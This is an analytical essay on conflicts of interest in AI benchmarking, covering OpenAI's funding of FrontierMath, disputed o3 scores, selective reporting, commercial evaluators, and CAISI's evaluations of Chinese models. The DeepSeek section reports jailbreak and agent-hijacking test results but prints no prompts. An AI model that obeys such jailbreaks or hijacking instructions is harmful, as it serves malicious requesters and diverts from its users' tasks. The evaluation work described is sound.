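On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the benchmark's problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark that same day, in a one-sentence footnote thanking OpenAI for its support. The footnote did not mention that OpenAI could see the problems. According to meemi, a user of the forum LessWrong, the revised paper went online about seven hours before OpenAI's livestream.

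In a January 2025 post, meemi pointed out that many of the mathematicians had not known OpenAI was paying for the work. They had signed confidentiality agreements and, to prevent leaks, were not supposed to discuss the problems by email or type them into shared online editors, but OpenAI, one of the companies whose models they were helping to test, had the answers. meemi writes that some contributors would have refused to take part had they known, and that many people accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would from OpenAI.

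Epoch AI gave its own account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, and Epoch AI approached several potential funders for the full project before making a deal with OpenAI. Under the contract, Epoch AI could tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it needed permission from OpenAI to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement and got permission only shortly before the o3 launch.

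OpenAI and Epoch AI share responsibility for the public silence, because OpenAI withheld permission to disclose and Epoch AI had agreed to the terms. Epoch AI was mainly responsible for leaving the mathematicians uninformed, because it could have told them more under the contract. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that it should have pushed harder for transparency.

### What OpenAI owned and could see

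OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It also has the solutions to all but 50 of them, which Epoch AI withheld. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study the problems its model got wrong, but Google could not do the same for its own model.

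Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't easily check such a promise, and it doesn't cover every way OpenAI could benefit from access to the problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, argues that a company can build better models faster if it can run a private test whenever it likes. This would lead to overfitting even if the company never trained on the answers.

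Nat McAleese of OpenAI also denied this, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". meemi came to find this plausible for o3, because work on the problems had begun only around September 2024, which left little time to use them. Fortune asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3, but the company had not replied when Meyer (2025) reported on the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*. Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about human-level AI, told the magazine that OpenAI should disclose its arrangements with Epoch AI and any direct or indirect training on the materials.

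Unlike its competitors, OpenAI had access to the problems, and a contract kept its role secret until the day it announced a record score. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

Besiroglu said the set of 50 held-out problems "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but Epoch AI was still finalising it at the time. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on those problems.

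### Two scores for o3

Epoch AI published its own result for o3, about 10%, in April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model. Chance can't explain the gap, because OpenAI's 25.2% and Epoch AI's 10% would be more than three standard errors apart even if OpenAI had used only 100 problems in December.

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, points to two other differences. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model, and Epoch AI had since changed the number of problems in the benchmark. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

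The amount of computation probably mattered as well. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, who said during the December livestream that o3 exceeded 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computation while answering. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure consistent with Epoch AI's, so the company had not hidden the difference. But its headline compared o3's best result with 2% for other models without showing that they had a similar amount of computation available.

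Memorised answers could in principle produce the same gap. Under the earlier contamination formula, a model with a true ability of 10% scores 25.2% if it has memorised about 17% of the problems. But a model trained on the answers would probably still have known many of them when OpenAI released it four months later. The released model's 10% is therefore evidence against memorisation, though weak evidence, because the two versions differed in ways OpenAI did not fully describe.

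A similar gap appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported more than 32% with a programming tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% in its own setup. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software, more computation or a different set of problems, but said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods. The 11% is the better figure for comparing o3-mini with another company's model, because Epoch AI can run both models in the same setup.

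### Comparing visible and held-out problems

Epoch AI now splits some results between the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and the rest. FrontierMath has four levels of difficulty, called tiers, and OpenAI also paid for the hardest, Tier 4. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Part of the benchmark | Model | OpenAI has the solutions | Only Epoch AI has the solutions |
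|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| Tier 4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The first row is what one would expect if OpenAI's access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.52 × 0.48/237 + 0.42 × 0.58/53) = 7.5 points

so the 10-point difference is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be luck. On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI could not see. Epoch AI considers neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences significant. An exact test for small samples agrees, since luck would produce a gap as large as the model's Tier 4 gap about 7% of the time. For GPT-5.2 Pro the figure is about 3%.

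A leak can't explain better scores on unseen problems. More likely, the held-out part of Tier 4 happens to be easier for these models. But if the two parts of Tier 4 differ in difficulty, the two parts of Tiers 1–3 may differ too, and that could hide an advantage or create a false one.

Testers can correct for this by including a model from a company without access. If a Google model solved 47% of the 237 problems and 42% of the 53, its five-point gap would be an estimate of the difference in difficulty. Five of GPT-5.4 Pro's ten points would then remain unexplained.

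Even if the parts were equally hard, the comparison could detect only a large effect. An advantage would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 21 points, to have an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. The held-out problems can therefore expose a model that has memorised many of the answers, but would probably miss a five-point gain from repeated tuning.

### The audit and the verifier

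In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The following month it released a second version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, together 42% of the original 350.

These errors make the old scores hard to interpret. If correct answers to a third of the problems were always marked wrong, the highest possible score was about 67%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1–3 was about three quarters of that. Scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

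Epoch AI lists OpenAI as its client for a FrontierMath data audit in 2026. Correcting a faulty test helps everyone who relies on it, but the way auditors look for errors can also favor the sponsor. For example, wrong answer keys might lower the scores of Models A and B by ten points each, on different problems. If the auditors check only the problems that A got wrong, A gains ten points and B gains none, even though every correction is right. The rankings stayed stable, which suggests that the FrontierMath audit had no such lopsided effect. Auditors can avoid this problem by checking every question, or by starting from the failures of several companies' models.

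A second contract from 2026 concerns FrontierMath: Open Problems, a newer collection of problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI selected them. Each problem has a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch AI alone owns this benchmark and that anyone can buy access to the verifiers from it. By July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer.

This arrangement is fairer than the one from 2024 because competitors can buy the same access and Epoch AI disclosed the sale when it launched the benchmark. OpenAI may still be the only developer that can check its models' attempts whenever it likes, but only because the others have chosen not to pay. Epoch AI does not list a price, so outsiders can't tell whether a small developer could afford the access.

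### Choosing which scores to advertise

A company can influence what the public learns from tests it doesn't own, because it decides which results to announce. Benchmarking-Cultures-25, Baack and colleagues' collection of 2025 announcements, covers 139 model releases from seven Western and four Chinese developers. Of its 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in only 16%.

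Companies can mislead readers with accurate scores by choosing which ones to report. Suppose Models A and B are equally good overall, but the gap between them varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each company has results for 40 benchmarks, and A's developer announces only the ten on which A does best compared with B. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the top quarter averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so A appears to lead by about 5 points. B's developer can choose ten other benchmarks and show B ahead by the same margin.

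The data can't show how often companies report selectively, because it doesn't include results they withheld. There are also innocent reasons for the variety in reported benchmarks. The releases include models that produce images, audio or video, which need different tests, and new benchmarks take time to spread. Companies may also publish further scores in technical documents, which Baack and colleagues excluded from their data. An independent tester could measure selective reporting by running each model on the benchmarks its developer omitted and checking whether it ranks lower on those than on the advertised ones.

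Companies also choose how to describe what a test measures. LiveCodeBench's makers designed it to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, while xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". The reasoning label has some basis, since solving programming problems requires reasoning, but a customer who sees a high score for "reasoning" may not realise that it comes entirely from code.

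None of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, potential harms or safety. Companies usually report those results in model cards, which fewer people read. A reader who sees only the announcements therefore learns about new abilities but almost nothing about their dangers. The tests Open Philanthropy funded, by contrast, concentrated on abilities that could be dangerous.

Criticism of a benchmark may do little to stop companies from using it. In July 2025, FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came afterwards. Baack and colleagues correctly conclude that the criticism did not stop its adoption. But the benchmark was new in 2025 and its use would normally have grown during the year, so we can't tell how many more companies would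 have used it without the criticism.

### Developers that write their own tests

AI developers created or helped create 36 of the 231 benchmarks, then reported their own models' scores on them. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Baack and colleagues found that 52.8% of the 36 dated from 2025, and they see a growing trend. Based on their percentages, developers' own tests made up about 19 of the 65 benchmarks published in 2025 (29%), compared with 17 of the 166 older ones (10%).

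That comparison probably exaggerates the trend. A developer can use its own test the day it is finished, while outside tests take time to become known. The outside benchmarks of 2025 may catch up in use within a few years.

A developer that funds and writes its own benchmarks has a clear conflict of interest. It can choose a subject in which its next model will do well, and its staff know the tasks and scoring rules before competitors do. But it also has a reason to write good tests, because it needs them to find its models' flaws.

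If the tasks in a developer's test are public, others can check whether the test favours the developer's models. OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified was the seventh most popular test in the 2025 announcements, so competitors evidently thought they could do well on it. OpenAI's later audit of the test is good evidence that a company can be honest about its own benchmark's faults, though OpenAI announced the faults when scores were rising more slowly and it had less to lose.

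### Businesses that sell tests and results

Scale AI, which made SWE-bench Pro, earns money by supplying AI developers with people who label data. It competes for the same spending as Mercor and Surge, which also help developers refine their models after the initial training, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). If Scale AI's benchmark reveals a weakness in a model, the developer may buy training data from Scale AI to fix it. Scale AI's staff also know what the test rewards. The company could reduce this conflict of interest by separating the staff who write its tests from those who sell training data, and by disclosing which tested developers are its customers.

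Arena, which runs the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, began as a university project funded by grants and donations. In September 2025 it launched a paid service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how users judge their models. Its annualized revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. The company, then called LMArena, said that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models (LMArena, 2026). Roof and Drew also list Microsoft as a customer in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

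Arena thus ranks the products of companies that pay it. They pay according to how much testing they use, so The Next Web cautions that the revenue isn't recurring like a subscription. A large customer that is unhappy with its rank could quickly spend less. Arena could please that customer without altering any votes, by showing its models in more battles or giving it more chances to test variants, both practices at issue in the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Sales of the new service can't explain those practices, because the dispute began in April 2025, five months before the launch. The hope of future sales could have played a part, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

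Arena's investors are another possible source of conflict. Arena raised $150 million in January 2026, in a round led by the venture capital firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm. Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins and Lightspeed also took part. Venture capital firms often invest in many AI companies, so an investor in Arena may own part of a company it ranks. Arena could publish any such overlaps alongside its list of investors. More reassuringly, the votes come from users, who have no stake in Arena's sales.

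Artificial Analysis runs other people's benchmarks, and some of its own, on many companies' models. Its founders say in an interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), that no one pays to appear on the public website. The company sells subscriptions to businesses choosing AI products and private tests to companies building them. It also offers "launch support" to model developers. Its early investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot.

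Businesses that buy AI want accurate comparisons, so their subscriptions give Artificial Analysis a reason to be honest. Income from AI developers creates the opposite pressure, especially if Artificial Analysis helps to launch a model and then ranks it. Its Intelligence Index is an average of several benchmarks, so it can please a developer without changing a score, for example by adding a test on which that developer's model does well. As the coding and science example showed, changing the weights can reverse a ranking.

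Artificial Analysis has a good defence against one way a developer could cheat, which is to give testers private access to a stronger model than the one it sells. The company also opens accounts that developers can't recognise and uses them to test the public version. The founders say no developer has objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't manipulate the results. Competitors are less useful as a check on which tests the company chooses, because each would prefer different ones.

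### Do benchmarks need company money?

Epoch AI defended its deal with OpenAI by pointing out that good tests at this scale require substantial resources, and said OpenAI had supplied technical expertise as well as money. AI companies also have models that nobody else can use yet. Without company support, a test may come too late, cost more than its makers can raise, or miss what the newest models can do.

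The argument about money is partly right. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* notes that reasoning models are expensive to test because they produce long answers, and that startups and academic laboratories struggle to pay. When Artificial Analysis began, running all its tests cost hundreds of dollars. By September 2026, a single evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost at least $17,000.

Philanthropic funders can also provide such sums. Open Philanthropy made several grants of $2 million to $3 million for individual benchmarks in 2024, the year that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Schmidt Sciences later supported a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems. Each has its own interests, but neither sells the models being tested. Epoch AI's search for other funders suggests that such money isn't always available when a project needs it.

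AI companies are harder to replace when a test needs access to an unreleased model. Only OpenAI could have run o3 in December 2024, for example. But a company can give testers access to a model without owning their questions. OpenAI gave Epoch AI early access to GPT-5.4, and AI companies have let government institutes test models before release.

Expertise is a weaker reason for a company to own a test. OpenAI's staff know how models fail and how to run them well, which helps in designing a test. But outside mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, and OpenAI's involvement did not prevent errors in 42% of them. Companies could advise on setup and scoring, as they already do for ARC-AGI-3, and leave the choice of questions to others.

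Together, these arguments justify letting companies contribute to benchmarks, but not giving them exclusive access to the answers or keeping the contract secret, since neither makes a test cheaper to build or more accurate. A company might refuse to pay unless it gets something in return, and OpenAI may have insisted on ownership in 2024. But OpenAI has since bought access to verifiers that Epoch AI owns and also offers to OpenAI's competitors, so at least one company will pay on fairer terms.

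### Disclosure, independence and held-out answers

Epoch AI now promises to publicly disclose industry funding and industry access to the data, and to tell contributors about both before they start work. These disclosures would have prevented much of the harm in the FrontierMath case, because mathematicians could have refused to take part or asked for more money. Readers could also have treated the 25.2% score more cautiously from the start.

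The timing of a disclosure matters because people rarely revise their first impression of a score. The disclosure also has to stay with the data when others republish it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), a chart page based on Epoch AI's results, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. But a reader who sees only the chart on social media may miss the note.

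Disclosure does not remove the sponsor's advantage, and Epoch AI's disclosure is incomplete. Epoch AI gives no amounts for its contracts with AI companies and may leave out those worth less than $30,000. Its clients have included Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on one developer's approval, but outsiders can't tell how much it depends on the industry. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry's success, though not obviously in any one developer's score.

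The best evidence of Epoch AI's editorial independence is that it published a score of about 10% for o3, far below the headline score from OpenAI, its sponsor. A tester without that freedom might have had to stay silent or use OpenAI's setup. But editorial independence doesn't let others check the work, because OpenAI owns the problems and Epoch AI needs permission to show them to an outside auditor. Sponsors could agree in advance to let a few independent experts inspect the questions in confidence.

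Withholding answers from the sponsor protects a benchmark better than relying on the sponsor's promises. This protection is weaker in the first three tiers, where Epoch AI withheld only some of the solutions. OpenAI has all the problems in those tiers and could pay mathematicians to work out the missing solutions. For Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 problems along with their solutions, which is more secure.

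A fairer design would choose the held-out problems at random and use only those for the headline score. This would make the score less precise. A score of 50% has a standard error of 6.9 points with 53 problems, compared with 2.9 points with all 290. A sponsor that wants a fair and precise test has to pay for more problems that it will never see.

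## Governments as evaluators with policy aims

A government agency that tests AI models has no model to sell, so it avoids AI companies' main conflict of interest, but it may still want a particular result. The clearest case is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce. CAISI is the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

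President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI must also assess the use of foreign AI, the state of international competition and possible foreign influence through "adversary" systems. NIST calls CAISI a key part of its efforts to secure and advance American leadership in AI, so the office that assesses the competition also has the job of helping the United States win it.

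### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20% more tasks.

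DeepSeek did much worse on security. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on it were 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. A bank in any country would want to know this before installing the model.

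Other parts of the evaluation had more to do with trade and foreign policy. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI chose a smaller American model to match V3.1's performance and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. Matching performance is reasonable, because a low price doesn't help if the model fails, but the result shows only that one American model was cheaper.

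CAISI listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, although downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. The number of users matters to a trade department, but it doesn't show whether a model is good or safe.

CAISI also measured how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one dataset, V3.1 aligned with such narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

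State censorship can distort a model's answers in ways users won't notice, so it is worth testing for. But the published scores cover only one government's narratives. A similar test with misleading claims by American officials might have shown whether the American models had a similar fault.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI's results by saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. The scores support his claim about performance for the models tested, but not his claim about foreign AI in general, because CAISI had tested only one foreign company.

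### From Kimi K2 Thinking to DeepSeek V4

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI considered it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. Its results relative to GPT-5 varied by test. Kimi trailed by half a point on MMLU-Pro and by 33.5 points on the hacking tasks of Cybench, but led by 1.3 points on a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament.

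CAISI called Kimi only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. That gain is nearly as large as Kimi's remaining gap to GPT-5 there, so "modest" describes the average improvement better than the one on CVE-Bench.

The evaluation again scored agreement with CCP talking points, which was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. These figures aren't comparable with those for V3.1 because CAISI had expanded the set of questions. CAISI also treated the score as a measure of censorship, although a model can repeat a talking point without refusing to discuss the subject.

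CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and described two of them as held-out. One was its own PortBench, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. The other was the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
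|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
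| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then exp(θᵢ − δⱼ). Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels out the difficulty, so the better model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

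DeepSeek V4 leads Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, even though Opus 4.6's 999 points should put it ahead on all of them. Those leads are only one to five points and some may be luck, but they suggest that a single number leaves out real differences between the models.

The choice of tasks therefore has a large effect on the measured gap. DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6 are nearly level on six of the benchmarks, where DeepSeek leads by an average of 0.7 points, but DeepSeek trails by 14 to 17 points on the other three. CAISI weights each domain equally, so these three make up half the total if the weights apply only to these nine benchmarks. Opus 4.6 leads by 4.8 points when the nine benchmarks are averaged and by 7.7 when the five domains are averaged.

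On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The three tests on which V4 trailed badly include both held-out tests, which could indicate overfitting or contamination on the public tests. But the third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is public and shows a similar gap, so V4 may simply be worse at hacking, rewriting software and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions.

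CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which guards well against choosing tests by their results. Its chart comparing the two sets of scores is less balanced, because the CAISI side shows only benchmarks where V4 lags.

### Which setup counts as fair

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives more detail about how CAISI runs its tests. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), another Chinese developer. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings. For the capability tests, CAISI disabled the outer safeguards of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. For the security tests, it left the American models' safeguards on and added none to the Chinese ones.

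Both choices favour the American models, though there are good reasons for each. The first reveals a model's full ability, and the second matches how people would run a downloaded model. But a customer who buys GPT-5.5 gets the protected version, which may refuse hacking tasks that the tested version solved.

CAISI made other choices that helped Z.ai. It used the company's own prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. It also reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks to rule out mistakes in running the model. Some of the findings were also favorable to GLM-5.2. No publicly available attack hijacked it, and its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Neither this assessment nor the one of DeepSeek V4 included a score for CCP narratives.

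How cheap DeepSeek V4 looks also depends on which model it is compared with. CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker or had much higher prices per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared V4 with Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking skills. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a task that both models solved reliably cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4 at advertised prices. A company choosing the cheapest adequate model needs CAISI's comparison, while one already using Opus 4.5 would learn more from AISI's.

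### Eight months, four months or 3%?

Other organisations have produced very different estimates of how far China trails the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, estimated the lag of Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 on two indexes. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reported a gap of about 3%, calculated by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. The Next Web (2026) cited a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index.

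| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with the American model of similar ability | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
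| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| China Daily | Top Chinese with top American models | about 3% |
| The Next Web | Best model from each country on Arena | 2.7% |

Some of these figures measure different things, and some come from different dates. Epoch AI's four-month estimate compares open models with closed ones, and some open models are American while some Chinese ones are closed. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap was about 9% in May 2026, when CAISI published its estimate for DeepSeek V4. It fell to 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and reached 3% only after DeepSeek released another model in September. The 3% figure therefore doesn't contradict CAISI's finding about V4.

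Kimi K3's two results differ because the evaluators chose different tasks. Agent tests and short programming problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index, and K3 does well on those. It did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did not gain full control of a target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

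Percentages are especially hard to interpret. On the three mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4's average is 2% below GPT-5.5's, but on ARC-AGI-2 its score is 42% below. The apparent gap between the models depends on the benchmark, and the small gap comes from tests that both have nearly saturated.

The 2.7% figure has a further problem. It comes from Arena, where the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of 1,464, but the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, its predictions would stay the same and the gap would shrink to 1.6%. The useful figure is the chance that voters prefer the American model:

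1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 56%

A gap measured in months is easier to understand, but it depends on when companies release models. If an American company holds back its best model for safety reasons, the measured gap shrinks even though Chinese models haven't improved. The gap also depends on the direction of counting. CAISI counts back to when American models reached the Chinese model's present level, but one can also count forward to when Chinese models will reach the present American level. In July 2026, scaling01's trend lines gave a gap of 6 months counting back, but 11 months counting forward to when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

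Estimates of a single model's lag can also be very uncertain. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out eight and five months earlier. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is from below GPT-5's score to above GPT-5.5's. Some of that error is probably common to all the models, so the gaps between their scores may be less uncertain than the individual scores.

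The estimates in months all show American models ahead in the first half of 2026, but they are less useful for deciding whether the lead was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's chart for V4 showed a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis' index showed a fairly steady one.

### Should governments run the tests?

Governments can get access that most testers can't. For example, CAISI tested American models with their safeguards disabled. Governments can also test what companies leave out. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, but CAISI measured all three. Legislators can question a public agency about its methods, and the agency doesn't lose customers if a company dislikes its score.

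The case against CAISI's neutrality is that its political superiors can have a stake in the result. The Commerce Department promotes American AI, so it benefits when its own testers find that American AI is better. The Decoder says CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's mandate also frames the results as a contest between countries, although a hospital comparing two models may care more about their error rates than about where they were made.

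It is less obvious which result an American official should want. In 2025, Lutnick cited a large gap to argue against relying on Chinese models. In 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the CCP used a small gap for a similar purpose. They warned that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, and cited NIST's finding that a Zhipu model was the best open-weight model at hacking. Their recommendations include building an American alternative. A government that can use either result has less reason to distort the scores, but the scores may also have little effect on its policy.

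The best available check on CAISI is a result from Britain's AISI, which found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's own hacking tasks. CAISI had also matched those two models. Britain has less reason than the United States to promote American companies, but it is a close ally and the two institutes work together, so agreement from a tester less friendly to the United States would be stronger evidence.

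### What outsiders can reproduce

Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek V4 and run it on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified or CTF-Archive. CAISI has published the agent software, the token limits and the statistical model it used. An outsider who collects results on individual tasks can therefore fit a similar model and check whether different weights change the lag. Download counts are also easy to check.

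The findings least favorable to DeepSeek V4 are harder to reproduce. PortBench is private, and outsiders need ARC Prize's cooperation to use the semi-private puzzles. CAISI's tests of hijacking and safeguards are also private, including a set of 30 malicious requests about hacking. Researchers can write similar tests, but if their results differ, they won't know whether CAISI made a mistake or asked different questions.

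Secrecy protects these tests from contamination, but CAISI could still let a few outside experts, including some from other countries, inspect the questions and regrade a sample of answers. To check the scores on political narratives, the experts would also need the list of claims that CAISI counts as misleading, because the scores depend on it.

### When a score has legal consequences

Under the EU's AI Act, a model's measured ability can change its developer's legal duties. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators assess these capabilities with technical tools that include benchmarks. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect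 the model from theft.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold, partly on the basis of benchmark results. It may need to, because a model below the threshold can be much more capable than one above it. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and scores 146 on the capabilities index, while GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ and scores about 126.

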